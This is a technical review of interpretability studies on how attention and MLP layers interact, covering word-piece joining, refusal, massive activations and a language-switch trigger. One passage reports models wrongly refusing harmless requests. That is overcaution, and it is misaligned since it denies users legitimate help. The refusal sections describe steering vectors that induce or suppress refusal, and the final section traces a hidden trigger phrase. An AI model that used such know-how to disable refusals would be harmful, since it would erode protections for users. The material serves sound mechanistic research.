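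Even this slight overlap may have nothing to do with the particular word, because real activations share directions that random vectors do not. Patrawala and colleagues had the same problem with layer writes in Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of −0.1 was a six-sigma event when compared with random vectors. But when compared with pairs of writes drawn independently from real activations, a typical case of cancellation, with a cosine of about −0.1 to −0.2, was only about a three-sigma event. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 to 0.07, which would make a single cosine of 0.053 unremarkable.

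One could check this directly by comparing the same writes with the embeddings of other words. If the average stayed near 0.05, the overlap would come from a shared direction, whereas if it fell to zero, the heads would be writing a weak trace of the right word.

### Whether the MLP composes or amplifies

Busigin and Pinter say that the MLP composes the attention signal with the local embedding. They do not claim that it amplifies a direction. Of the four claims that researchers call amplification, their design addresses only composition. The low cosine with the word's embedding is consistent with composition, but it doesn't rule out strict amplification, because the MLP could still add to whatever direction the heads wrote.

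The MLP patch doesn't fully establish composition either. The MLP's output on "po|or" includes whatever it writes at "or" regardless of the preceding piece. Patching that output into "po|et" supplies information about "or" that the failed run lacks, which could move the result towards "poor" even if layer 1 doesn't combine the pieces. The control doesn't test this possibility because its unrelated word shares neither piece with "poor".

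A stricter control would take the MLP output from "err|or" and patch it into "po|et". If this moved the result nearly as far towards "poor", the MLP would mainly be supplying the last piece. An analyst could also apply the difference-of-differences test for composition to the MLP's output on "po|or", "err|or", "po|et" and "err|et". It doesn't matter that "err|et" isn't a word, because the test uses only the MLP's output. Some component has to combine the pieces, and the layer 1 MLP is a plausible candidate, but the patch doesn't show how much of its 53% comes from combining them.

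Busigin and Pinter also scaled the MLP's output up and down, and the score changed smoothly. This is weak evidence against a threshold in the MLP, because only varying the size of the attention write could reveal one. It is somewhat better evidence against a threshold in the later layers. If those layers responded only once the MLP's write reached a certain size, the score should have jumped, unless the jumps occurred at different scales for different words and averaged out.

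Experiments that vary the input do find jumps. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the residual vector at the last position, just after the first layer, and moved it in 50 steps from its value in one prompt to its value in another. When the prompts ended in words with different roles, such as "very" and "in", the model's final vector hardly moved at first, then changed abruptly and settled again. For near-synonyms such as "mist" and "dust", the change was close to linear.

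Janiak and colleagues measured the combined response of all the remaining layers, so the jumps they found needn't come from any one MLP. Their results still show that a model can respond abruptly to a gradual change at this depth.

The experiment that would settle the question for Llama 2 scales the three heads' write in the layer 1 MLP's input and measures that MLP's own response:

```
R(α) = ⟨ r , m( x − (1 − α)(v − v̄) ) ⟩
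```

Here x is the MLP's input on a successful split, v is the heads' combined write, v̄ is the average of v over many words, and m is the MLP with its normaliser's divisor held fixed. The direction r should be chosen beforehand, for example as the whole word's residual vector after layer 1 minus the average over words.

A sharp bend in R for individual words would reveal a threshold. Measuring along v − v̄ instead of r would show whether the MLP amplifies or damps what the heads wrote. Repeating the run with a different last piece would test composition, since the response along r should then shrink or disappear. The analyst would also need to measure a baseline for layer 1, because Dam and Gopalakrishnan's average gains for gated MLPs start about an eighth of the way up each model.

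### What later MLPs add

An earlier account of the same model gives later layers a larger role. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) compared the last piece's residual vector with every input embedding. For artificially split words, the whole word was often the closest match only from layer 8 onwards, and the match rate peaked at over 80% in layer 15. They agree that attention gathers the pieces in the first few layers, but they think the MLPs' role begins around layers 3 to 4, and they describe it as retrieving the word from a lexicon stored in the MLP weights.

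To test this, Kaplan and colleagues removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could read from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs had almost no effect. Some of this fall is expected, because they used the same kind of match to select the outputs and to judge the result. Their test on capital cities avoids this problem. With the country's name split in two, the model named the capital in 88% of cases. This fell to 74% when they removed random MLP outputs and to 41% when they removed those that matched the country.

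These results are compatible with a relay in layer 1. When Busigin and Pinter patch layer 1, the change affects every later layer, so their 53% includes whatever later MLPs do with the new signal. The information can arrive in layer 1 and only later take a form that resembles the word's embedding. Busigin and Pinter could also predict the outcome early, using a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 2. Given one split from the top fifth for canonicity and one from the bottom fifth, the probe ranked the one from the top fifth higher about 94% of the time.

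To separate the layer 1 MLP's contribution from that of the later MLPs, an analyst could repeat the attention patch with the layer 1 MLP free and all later MLPs frozen, then with only the layer 1 MLP frozen. If the first run kept most of the 53%, the later MLPs would matter little for the final vector. The layer 1 MLP would not be essential if the second run kept most of it.

### Longer words

Words split into more pieces take more layers to join. Busigin and Pinter patched the whole residual vector at the last position, one layer at a time, to find the first layer where this closed 80% of the gap. It was layer 2 for words of two pieces, layer 5 for three and only layer 6 for six.

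Part of the signal travels through the middle pieces. Busigin and Pinter took pairs of successful and failed splits that differ only in their first piece, and replaced the residual vectors at the middle positions of the successful split with those from the failed one. Because the middle pieces are the same in both runs, the replacement can only remove information that those positions had received from the first piece. Canonicity fell by at most 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words. Each middle position mattered for two or three layers, and these layers came about one layer later with each step along the word. Replacing all the middle positions at once in five-piece words did 1.6 times as much damage as the separate replacements added together, so the routes partly compensate for one another.

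So a relay can run through several positions before it reaches the relevant MLP. An analyst who patches only heads at the last position would find the final step and miss the earlier ones.

### Twelve models and their positional encodings

Busigin and Pinter repeated the main tests in eleven more models and found both stages in all of them, at depths that varied with how each model encodes position. Learned absolute encoding adds a trained vector for each position to the token's embedding. Rotary encoding and ALiBi both make attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, and ALiBi does this by subtracting a penalty that grows with distance. The table gives the first layer at which patching the last position closes 80% of the gap.

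| Encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Llama 2-7B, Gemma-2-2B, GPT-J-6B, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM-7B1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo-1.3B, two OPT models | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

This measure shows when the information has reached the last position, whether or not an MLP has combined it yet. To study the MLP stage, Busigin and Pinter replaced MLP outputs in successful runs with those from failed ones. This did the most damage in layers 1 to 4 in the rotary models, and much later, around the middle of the network, in the models with learned positions. The damage never peaked before the layers in which attention read the first piece.

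The two stages can't happen in the same layer in four of the six rotary models, GPT-J and the three Pythia models, because these use parallel blocks. In GPT-J, the residual stream after layer 1 closes 83% of the gap before any MLP has read layer 1's attention output.

Position encoding separates the models cleanly by layer number, but less cleanly by share of total depth. For two-piece words, Pythia-1B reaches 80% at layer 3 of 16 and GPT-2 XL at layer 7 of 48, which is proportionally earlier. The twelve models are also not independent cases, because some belong to the same family. Leaving out BLOOM, four families use rotary encoding and three use learned positions. A random division of seven families into groups of four and three would exactly match the split by encoding one time in 35, and Busigin and Pinter compared seven properties, including encoding. The closest comparison is between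 GPT-J and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which share a tokenizer, training data and activation function and reach 80% at layers 1 and 5, respectively. But they differ in size and block design as well as in encoding.

Position encoding doesn't seem to determine when the finished word becomes readable. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split questions into single characters and checked which of the original tokens they could decode at each layer. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B both use rotary encoding, yet most tokens became readable in early layers in Gemma, while only about a quarter did in Llama and the rest followed in middle to late layers. Removing that early quarter still badly damaged Llama's answers, while removing word directions only in later layers had little effect. Dating the process by when words become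 readable would therefore place it too late in Llama.

Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that a head with access to relative position can find the previous piece in one step, whereas a model with learned positions must first identify which token is the previous one. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt this in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. Using only the weights, they split the attention scores in GPT-2 small's first layer into terms for position and terms for token content. The position terms already favour nearby tokens, and the content terms favour pieces that belong together. For the piece "iens", head 7's content score is highest for "sap" out of 50,257 tokens.

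A model with learned positions can therefore prefer the right neighbour from the first layer. But the preference covers several nearby tokens, so it may be too broad to bring over one piece without mixing in others. Kamoda and colleagues also analysed only where heads attend, so their result doesn't show whether those heads write anything that a later MLP can use. To test the explanation directly, one could train two small models that differ only in positional encoding and run the shared-piece patches on both.

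## Refusal: recognising harmful requests and writing the refusal

A chat model starts its answer after fixed template text that follows every request. The last template token is the same for harmful and harmless requests, so only attention can bring information about the request to the position where the answer begins, as with the split words that shared their last piece. The later MLPs would then have to turn that information into a refusal.

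Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, argue that attention layers recognise harmful requests and MLPs write the refusal. They compared 18 base models, trained only to predict text, with versions post-trained as assistants. The models come from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and have 1 to 27 billion parameters. They tested the models on 100 pairs of harmful and benign requests with closely matched sentence structures.

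### Two scores for a layer's write

To measure recognition, Weng and colleagues trained linear probes to tell harmful prompts from benign ones, using one probe for each attention layer's whole write and one for each MLP's write. They trained on 70 pairs of prompts and tested on the other 30. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random benign one, where guessing gives 0.5. They also measured how much each write changed the AUC of a probe on the residual stream.

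To measure refusal, they applied the logit lens to the stream, which gives a logit z for every token. The refusal evidence score of a stream vector x is

```
RES(x) = log Σ_(r ∈ R) exp z_r(x) − log Σ_(c ∈ C) exp z_c(x)
```

R contains eight tokens typical of refusals, such as "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and C contains eight typical of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Here". The refusal writing score, RWS, is the change in RES when a module adds its write. For an MLP that reads y and writes m,

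```
RWS = RES(y + m) − RES(y)
ΔRWS = average RWS on harmful prompts − average RWS on benign prompts
```

If an MLP raises RES from −1 to 2 on harmful prompts and from −3 to −2 on benign ones, its scores are 3 and 1, and ΔRWS is their difference, 2. The subtraction removes any refusal evidence that the MLP writes equally on both kinds of prompt.

The ΔRWS values of all attention layers and MLPs sum to the final difference in RES between harmful and benign prompts, because the residual stream at the template token starts out the same for both. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attention layers contribute −0.05 to this sum and the MLPs contribute 12.32. But RWS is a logit-lens score, so attention can score near zero even if the MLPs depend entirely on it.

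The score also depends on the length of the stream vector. Suppose "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 4 logits, and an MLP writes a vector three quarters as long as the stream vector, at right angles to it and to the directions that affect either token. The stream vector becomes 1.25 times as long and the lead falls to 3.2 logits, so the MLP scores −0.8 even though it added nothing along either token's direction.

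### What post-training changes

In all 36 models, harmfulness was more readable in attention writes than in MLP writes, as measured by AUC averaged over layers. The difference was largest in the early layers. Early attention writes also made harmful and benign prompts easier to separate in the stream, while MLP writes left this about the same or made it slightly worse. The choice of position explains part of this. In the tuned models, a probe on the stream at the template token performs at chance until attention has written something there, and an MLP can rearrange that information but can't add to it.

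More surprisingly, post-training did not systematically raise the AUC for either kind of module. The base models already carried readable information about harmfulness. Post-training instead changed how the modules wrote refusal. Net MLP refusal writing (the sum of ΔRWS over all MLPs) rose in all 18 pairs, while net attention writing rose in 12. Net MLP writing also exceeded net attention writing in every tuned model.

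| Measure | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of layers | 23.01% | 63.86% |
| Negative writing divided by positive writing, MLPs | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Negative writing divided by positive writing, attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Positive writing relative to control words, MLPs | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Positive writing relative to control words, attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |

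If the ratio of negative to positive writing is above 1, the layers together favour refusal less on harmful prompts than on benign ones. The last two rows compare writing towards the refusal words with writing towards 16 sets of control words. They show that the tuned MLPs don't simply write more strongly in every direction.

The shift to late layers is less certain than the overall increase. If MLPs wrote equally in all layers, about 25% would fall in the last quarter, close to the median for the base models. But Weng and colleagues gave the tuned models a chat template and the base models the bare request, so they also measured at different positions. When they gave both versions of six models the same plain text, net MLP writing was still higher after post-training in all six, but the late share rose in only two. In Gemma-3-12B it rose from 21.29% to 60.81%, while in Llama-3.1-8B it fell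 from 25.41% to 22.60%. The layers where MLPs write therefore seem to depend heavily on the prompt format.

Three other readouts, each used on three models, tested whether the result depended on the choice of words. One used "I" as its refusal token, following *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). The other two used words that distinguished the models' refusals from their compliant answers on separate prompts. Including the original word lists, there were 12 combinations of model and readout, and the MLPs' net writing exceeded attention's in 11 of them. The exception was Qwen3-8B with the longer data-driven lists, where the MLPs scored 7.16 and attention scored 7.73. With the original lists, the MLPs in that model scored 16.73 and attention scored −1.94.

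The words can therefore greatly change how credit is divided, though the MLPs usually get more of it. All four readouts also use the unembedding, so their agreement doesn't remove the logit lens's bias towards later components.

Six of the Qwen models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Harmfulness remained readable during the reasoning, but net MLP refusal writing stayed weak until just before the visible answer, where its median was 16.76, compared with 13.94 at the same point with reasoning switched off. Most words in the lists are ways to begin an answer, so a low score during the reasoning is poor evidence that the MLPs there don't use the harmfulness information.

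### Patching attention and restoring the MLPs

None of these scores tests whether the MLPs respond to what attention wrote. Weng and colleagues tested this with interventions, reported in an appendix. They first swapped one attention layer's write between the harmful and benign prompts of a pair. The swap moved the final RES in the expected direction but only slightly changed the refusal writing of the MLP in the same layer. If MLPs respond to the attention write, most of the response must come from later layers.

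The main experiment patches several attention layers at once at the position where the answer begins. It has three conditions: an unpatched run, a run with the attention writes from the other prompt, and a run with the same patch in which a group of later MLPs keep their unpatched outputs. With S for the final RES in each condition,

```
total effect     T = S(patched) − S(unpatched)
blocked part     B = S(patched) − S(patched, MLPs restored)
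remaining part   R = S(patched, MLPs restored) − S(unpatched)
T = B + R
```

They ran it on 100 prompt pairs in both directions for four models, three of them with reasoning both on and off, for seven configurations in total. They chose the layers beforehand from the probe and refusal writing scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they patched attention in layers 11 to 13 and restored the MLPs in layers 14 to 18. The table covers the runs without reasoning. "Blocked" is B divided by T, and the last column gives the number of the 100 benign prompts that the model refused in each of the three conditions.

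| Model | Blocked, harmful write into benign prompt | Blocked, benign write into harmful prompt | Refusals: unpatched, patched, restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | no clear total effect | 11, 24, 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 69% | 11, 39, 14 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82% | 87% | 14, 58, 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 11% | 29, 29, 31 |

In the first three models, most of the patch's effect on the refusal score depended on the selected MLPs, and restoring them also undid most of the extra refusals. The published figures imply that patching writes from harmful prompts into benign ones closed about a quarter of the RES gap between harmful and benign prompts in Llama, and about 60% in Qwen3-8B and Gemma. With reasoning on, the patch hardly changed how many benign prompts the models refused.

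A second test compares MLPs with attention at the same depth. Weng and colleagues chose a set of later layers using 50 pairs. Then, on the other 50 pairs, they restored either the MLP writes or the attention writes in those layers.

| Model | Removed by restoring MLPs | Removed by restoring attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

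The 95% confidence interval for the difference is above zero in all three models. A negative figure means the patch had a larger effect when the later attention layers could not respond, so their response had been reducing that effect.

This comparison gives attention little chance to pass the signal on. The patch changes the stream at only one position. Later MLPs read the patched vector directly, while later heads at that position read mostly from earlier positions, which stay the same. The patch can still change where those heads attend and what they copy from their own position. The result shows only that later MLPs pass on more of a change at this position than later heads do, not that MLPs matter more than heads in everything that leads to a refusal.

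The choice of MLP layers also makes a large difference. In Llama, the blocked share was 64% when MLP layers 14 to 18 were restored but only 26.5% when layers 22 and 23 were, although the attention layers also differed between the two tests. As a control, Weng and colleagues restored one random set of later MLPs, the same size as the selected set. For harmful writes patched into benign prompts, the random set blocked 30.4% in Qwen3-8B, less than half as much as the selected layers. In Gemma it blocked 73.5%, against 82.3% for the selected layers, though both sets included layer 32. Each selected set blocked more than its random counterpart, but only the Qwen3-8B result suggests that the effect depends on a few particular MLPs.

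This is good evidence that later MLPs mediate much of what attention contributes to refusal in three of the four models. However, the patch replaces the combined output of every head in several layers, and restoring an MLP cancels its response in every direction, including any response to components between the patched heads and the MLP. The experiment therefore can't show which heads matter, which directions they write in, or whether the MLPs strengthen those directions or convert them. The probes don't identify the subspace either, because a direction that separates harmful from benign prompts isn't necessarily one that the MLPs read.

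### Heads and MLPs along a refusal direction

One candidate for the subspace is a direction from earlier work, the average residual stream over harmful prompts minus the average over harmless ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* examines the eight heads that write most strongly along such a direction at the last token. Those heads normally attend to the instruction, so they are plausible sources of the signal that later MLPs amplify.

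*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) compares heads and MLPs by the cosine between their writes and a refusal direction. Several heads wrote towards refusal only on harmful prompts, while the MLPs did so on both harmful and harmless ones. Attention accounted for most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction, which seems to contradict the finding that MLPs do most of the selective writing.

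Both results could be right if heads write the refusal direction selectively and late MLPs convert it into scores for words such as "Sorry". The MLPs' steady output along the direction would then be mostly co-writing, which ΔRWS subtracts. Neither paper tests this explanation. A cosine also doesn't measure length, so an MLP could write much more along the direction on harmful prompts without its cosine changing.

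A single head may be too small a unit for analysing refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) examined harmless requests that a Llama model wrongly refused. Replacing the output of one of the strongest heads with its output from a prompt the model had answered changed the decision in only 3 of 49 cases. This result makes it unlikely that one head carries most of the signal, although a head could still move the refusal score by a useful amount without changing the decision.

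Later attention heads can also amplify an earlier head's signal. In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), a head in layer 17 responds to politically sensitive content, and heads in later layers increase the signal's effect on the output. Removing the layer 17 head only partly reduced the direct logit contributions of five of the six later heads tested.

### What an added refusal vector does

Cheng and colleagues added a refusal vector s to the residual stream and followed it through the model. For their main experiments, they obtained s by subtracting averages as above and added it at every position of the prompt and the answer. They used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, starting at layers 15, 12 and 20 respectively.

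Their derivation shows what a head writes because of s. They treat vectors as rows, so matrices stand on the right. With γ for the normaliser's learned weights and α for the strength of the added vector, the head reads this at position j:

```
norm(x_j + αs) = (x_j ⊙ γ) / c_j + α (s ⊙ γ) / c_j
c_j = root mean square of (x_j + αs)
```

The head then multiplies each position's vector by its OV matrix and adds up the results according to its attention weights. Because s is the same everywhere, it can move outside the sum:

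```
write at i = Σ_j (A_ij / c_j) (x_j ⊙ γ) W_OV + α [ Σ_j A_ij / c_j ] (s ⊙ γ) W_OV
```

Cheng and colleagues call (s ⊙ γ)W_OV the head's steering value vector. Its direction depends only on s and the weights, while the text affects how much of it the head writes. In Gemma, the unembedding maps the steering value vector of head 1 in layer 16 to words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". Some heads write the opposite of such concepts, so the combined effect of all the heads can be smaller than you would expect from the strongest ones.

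The control runs with frozen attention weights, frozen values and altered MLP inputs affected the three models differently. A further run isolated the steering value vectors. The table gives the fall in success rate in percentage points. The average covers all three models and two tasks, inducing and suppressing refusal. The other columns cover only inducing refusal of harmless prompts.

| Change to the steered run | Average | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
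|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze attention weights | 8.83 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Freeze the heads' value vectors | 64.00 | 57 | 96 | 47 |
| Subtract s from the heads' value inputs | 47.00 | 35 | 86 | 17 |
| Subtract s from the MLPs' inputs | 45.17 | 29 | 50 | 60 |

Freezing the value vectors removes all of s's effect on them, including its indirect effect through earlier heads and MLPs. Subtracting s from the value inputs removes only the direct effect, which is the steering value vectors. On average, this subtraction accounts for 73.4% of the loss from freezing the values, so s has a large direct effect on what heads copy.

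Freezing attention weights causes only a small loss, partly because s is added at every position. Suppose a head divides its attention 0.7 to 0.3 between two positions where c is 10 and 12. The sum of A/c is 0.095. Reversing the attention changes the sum only to 0.088, because the head finds s at both positions. In an ordinary prompt, the harmful content occupies particular tokens, and a head that stopped attending to them would lose it. The 8.83 points are therefore weak evidence about whether attention patterns matter when a model recognises a real harmful request.

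Subtracting s from the MLPs' inputs tests how much the MLPs respond to the vector the researchers added. It doesn't remove what the heads wrote in response to s, including their steering value vectors. The 45.17 points therefore measure the direct route from s to the MLPs, and the heads could also be relaying a signal to the MLPs.

Edge attribution scores suggest such a relay is possible. Among the highest-scoring connections, 48% to 72% started at an attention head and 50% to 56% ended at an MLP, depending on the model. Cheng and colleagues count starting and ending points separately, so their totals don't show how many connections run from a head to an MLP. They acknowledge that they did not inspect the MLPs in depth.

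An added direction may also fade before it reaches the output. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added a harmfulness direction at layer 10 of a multilingual mixture-of-experts model. This raised the log-probability of a refusal token, measured at that layer, by 1.7 nats, but the increase disappeared within about two layers. At layer 18 the log-probability was −39.7, slightly below the −38.4 without the added direction.

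No increase appeared at the output, though some should have if conversion caused the fade in the middle layers. Conversion could otherwise explain the fade, because the unembedding might not read the new direction. Adding the direction again for each generated token did produce refusals. Cheng and colleagues also add s at every generated token, so their success rates may include effects that build up over an answer and would be missing from a single pass.

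### Joining the two results in one model

Both studies find that later MLPs and what attention layers write affect refusal, and that the MLPs' share differs between models. They disagree about how much later attention contributes, probably because Cheng and colleagues changed every position and Weng and colleagues changed one. The first study identifies directions that individual heads write but doesn't remove them from the MLPs' inputs, while the second links attention to later MLPs without identifying the heads or their directions. Neither measures gain, so even together they don't show that an MLP amplifies what a head wrote.

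Both studies include Qwen3-8B without reasoning, so it would be a good model for testing the connection. Weng and colleagues patched attention in layers 18 to 21 and restored MLPs in layers 21 to 23. Cheng and colleagues found that the steering value vector of head 10 in layer 20 points towards words meaning "should not" and "violates". An analyst could check whether this head writes more of that direction on harmful prompts than on their benign partners. It may not, because s comes from template tokens after the instruction, while the head may read quite different vectors from the instruction itself.

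If the difference is there, the analyst could remove only that part of the head's write from the input of each later MLP, then measure the gain and the change in the scores of refusal words. A negligible response would not rule out a relay, since refusal may depend on many heads. The analyst would then need to repeat the test with their combined write.

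## Other cases, from strong amplification to none

In refusal and in the joining of word pieces, later MLPs account for a good part of the effect of attention's writes. Their role varies more widely in other behaviours. In one, a single MLP makes a vector hundreds of times larger. In another, the MLP that produces the answer comes more than twenty layers after the last of the heads. In two more, the evidence for an MLP stage is weak.

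### Comparing numbers

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with two digits above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, identified the small part of the network that does this and found that the final MLPs boost the probability of end years later than the start year. Some related tasks activate the same components.

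The digits "32" appear at an earlier position than the one where the model makes its prediction, so only attention can bring them there. "Boost" refers here to the output, not to the direction the heads write. If the MLPs only strengthened a copy of "32", the model would favour 32 as the end year, which is not later than the start year. The MLPs have to turn one number into higher scores for the 67 numbers from 33 to 99, so this is conversion rather than amplification.

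### Adding numbers in a two-layer model

A small model trained for the purpose can be explained more completely. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a transformer on problems such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?". Addition is modulo 59, so 42 + 19 gives 2. The model has two layers with one attention head each, an MLP only in the second layer, and no biases or normalisation.

In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable name in front of it, and the "=" position attends to the two terms of the addition. In the second layer, the "=" position attends to the numbers that belong to those terms. If a and b are the two numbers, the MLP's input should then point along

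```
OV₂(a) + OV₂(b)
```

where OV₂ is the second head's OV circuit applied to a number's embedding. The cosine between this sum and the actual input was close to 1, and far higher than for shuffled numbers. Cosine ignores length, and attention weights sum to one, so the head probably writes about half of this sum. The input was also nearly the same whether the prompt gave the numbers directly or through variables.

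Linear probes could not predict the answer from the vector before the MLP, but they could from the vector after it. The failure before the MLP doesn't mean that information is missing, because both numbers are already there. A linear readout of a sum gives each candidate answer c a score of the form

```
s_c(a, b) = p_c(a) + q_c(b)
```

and no score of this form can get modular addition right. Take two values a and a′ for the first number and let b run through all 59 values. The right answers for a run through every candidate once, and so do those for a′. It follows that

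```
Σ_b [ s_(a+b)(a, b) + s_(a′+b)(a′, b) ] = Σ_b [ s_(a′+b)(a, b) + s_(a+b)(a′, b) ]
```

The left side adds up the scores of right answers, and the right side adds up the scores of wrong ones. If the readout got all of these sums right, the left side would have to be larger. So for any two values of a, at least one must produce an error. At most one value of a can therefore be free of errors, which means at least 58 errors in the 3,481 possible sums, or an accuracy of at most 98.3%.

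If the MLP responded to each number separately, its output would again be a sum of two parts, and the same limit would apply. Exoo and colleagues fed the MLP only OV₂(a) + OV₂(b), applied the unembedding to its output, and got 99.94% of all pairs right. The MLP must therefore respond to the two numbers jointly, which makes this composition. Unlike in the word-piece case, the head supplies both numbers, and the local token is always "=".

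The weights suggest how the MLP does it. Each neuron's input is close to a sum of two waves:

```
cos(2πk a/59 + α) + cos(2πk b/59 + β)
```

A nonlinearity can turn such a sum into a function of a + b. For example, squaring it produces the product of the two cosines, which contains the cosine of the sum of their angles. This computes a new value from what the head wrote, without needing to amplify any signal along the direction the head wrote it in.

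The model was also 99.4% accurate on pairs of numbers that never occurred together in training and 99.6% accurate on variables in positions where it had never seen them, so it did not merely memorise sums. But its head has 128 dimensions, as many as the residual stream, so the architecture does not force the head to write into a small subspace. The detailed analysis covers only one training run.

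### How one MLP multiplies the first token's vector

In many language models, a few coordinates of the vector at the first position suddenly become hundreds of times larger. Researchers call these values massive activations, and two papers trace them to early MLPs. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) places the jump in the seventh of Qwen3 8B's 36 layers, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places it in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. Later layers barely change the enlarged coordinates until one or a few components near the end of the model cancel them by writing the opposite values.

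Sun and colleagues worked out the arithmetic for Llama 2 7B. At the first token, Swish(t) is close to t for the neurons that matter, so each of them multiplies its gate input by its linear input. Their gate and linear weights point in nearly the same direction, which turns the product into something close to a square. For each affected coordinate k,

```
m_k ≈ λ_k (s · z)² = λ_k n cos²(s, z)
```

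where z is the normalised vector, n is the number of stream dimensions, s is a direction of length 1 that nearly all the affected coordinates share, and λ_k is a large constant fixed by the weights. Because s is shared, the coordinates rise together and keep fixed proportions. Raising the cosine between z and s from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the output by 81. Most tokens have almost no component along s, so the same MLP leaves them at an ordinary size.

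Halving the cosine cuts the output to a quarter, whereas the output of a linear MLP would only halve. A dose test is meant to find this kind of disproportionate response.

Shi and colleagues attribute the growth to the normaliser and the MLP together. At layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector is concentrated in coordinates where the normaliser's learned weights are large, so it leaves the normaliser longer than the other tokens' vectors, and the MLP multiplies it further. Sun and colleagues fold the learned weights into the MLP's matrices before analysing them, so the two accounts can describe the same product but divide it differently between the normaliser and the MLP.

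Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, changed the weights directly. In the second-layer MLP of Llama-3-8B, they found the five neurons with the largest activations on the start-of-text token and switched them off by setting their gate and linear input weights to zero. Average perplexity on three text collections rose from 8.2 to 122.7. When they instead kept these five neurons and switched off all the others in that MLP, it rose only to 21.0.

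The model thus depends more on five neurons than on thousands of others in the same MLP. But the rise in perplexity measures how much later layers depend on the enlarged vector, not how much the MLP enlarged it. In these models, the enlarged vector makes the first token easy to pick out for heads that have nothing useful to copy.

### Whether attention sets off the jump

Sun and colleagues found that between 98.4% and 99.9% of vocabulary entries, depending on the model, produce a massive activation in first position. The same entries rarely do so later in a text. Llama and Qwen models use rotary position encoding, which adds nothing to the embeddings, so a token enters the first layer as the same vector at every position. MLPs process each position separately, so the difference between positions must come from attention.

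The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1 and the attention layer writes

```
Σ_h W_O^h W_V^h x
```

where x is the token's normalised vector. This map is the same for every text. Sun and colleagues argue that it moves the first token's vector towards s, which would make this a relay whose source and destination are the same position. Full stops and newlines can take a similar route. In early layers they attend mostly to themselves, which imitates the first token's situation.

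The comparison of positions also leaves open the possibility that the first token's vector would reach s without attention, while at later positions, what heads copy from other tokens may push the vector away from s. An analyst could test this by subtracting the attention writes from the first token's vector before the MLP reads it. If the jump disappears, attention triggers it. Shi and colleagues looked for the cause inside the layer where the jump happens and considered only the normaliser and the MLP, so their analysis doesn't show whether attention triggers the jump.

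In a text that consists of one token repeated, with no start marker, every source vector is identical, so a head writes the same vector at each position however it distributes its attention. All positions then carry the same vector through every layer. If the first token produces a massive activation, so must every repetition. Being first therefore matters only because the first token has no different tokens to attend to.

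### Large growth without a measured gain

This is the strongest amplification of all the cases in the everyday sense, but it is less clear whether it is amplification in the strict sense. The MLP reads the direction s and writes into a few fixed coordinates. Unless s has a sizeable positive component along what the MLP writes, the MLP is converting the signal into a much larger one in another direction. Neither paper reports the gain along the direction attention writes.

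Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs to see which parts of the design the growth requires. All the models except the one in the last row place the normaliser in the standard position.

| Design | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU MLPs | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| GELU MLPs | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Single linear layers instead of MLPs | 688 | 12.5 |
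| Attention layers instead of MLPs | 637 | 10.8 |
| SwiGLU MLPs with a second normaliser on each block's output | 520 | 9.8 |

MLPs with a nonlinearity produce much larger values in one step, while the linear and attention-only designs build them up over several layers. The last row shows that a model can predict text just as well with far smaller values. A model that develops the enlarged vector during training can depend on it heavily, as Llama-3-8B does, even though training could have produced an equally good model without one.

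Measurements of a relay at ordinary positions should exclude the first token, because its gain would dominate an average over positions and does not reflect how MLPs process information that a head has copied from elsewhere.

### A language switch that waits for the last layer

Gaperon-8B is an open 32-layer model with a harmless built-in switch. A fixed three-word Latin phrase (nine tokens) makes it continue an English text in French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the switch by activation patching. They replaced the phrase's embeddings with noise, restored one component's output at the last position to its value from the intact run, and measured how much of the gap between French and English logits returned.

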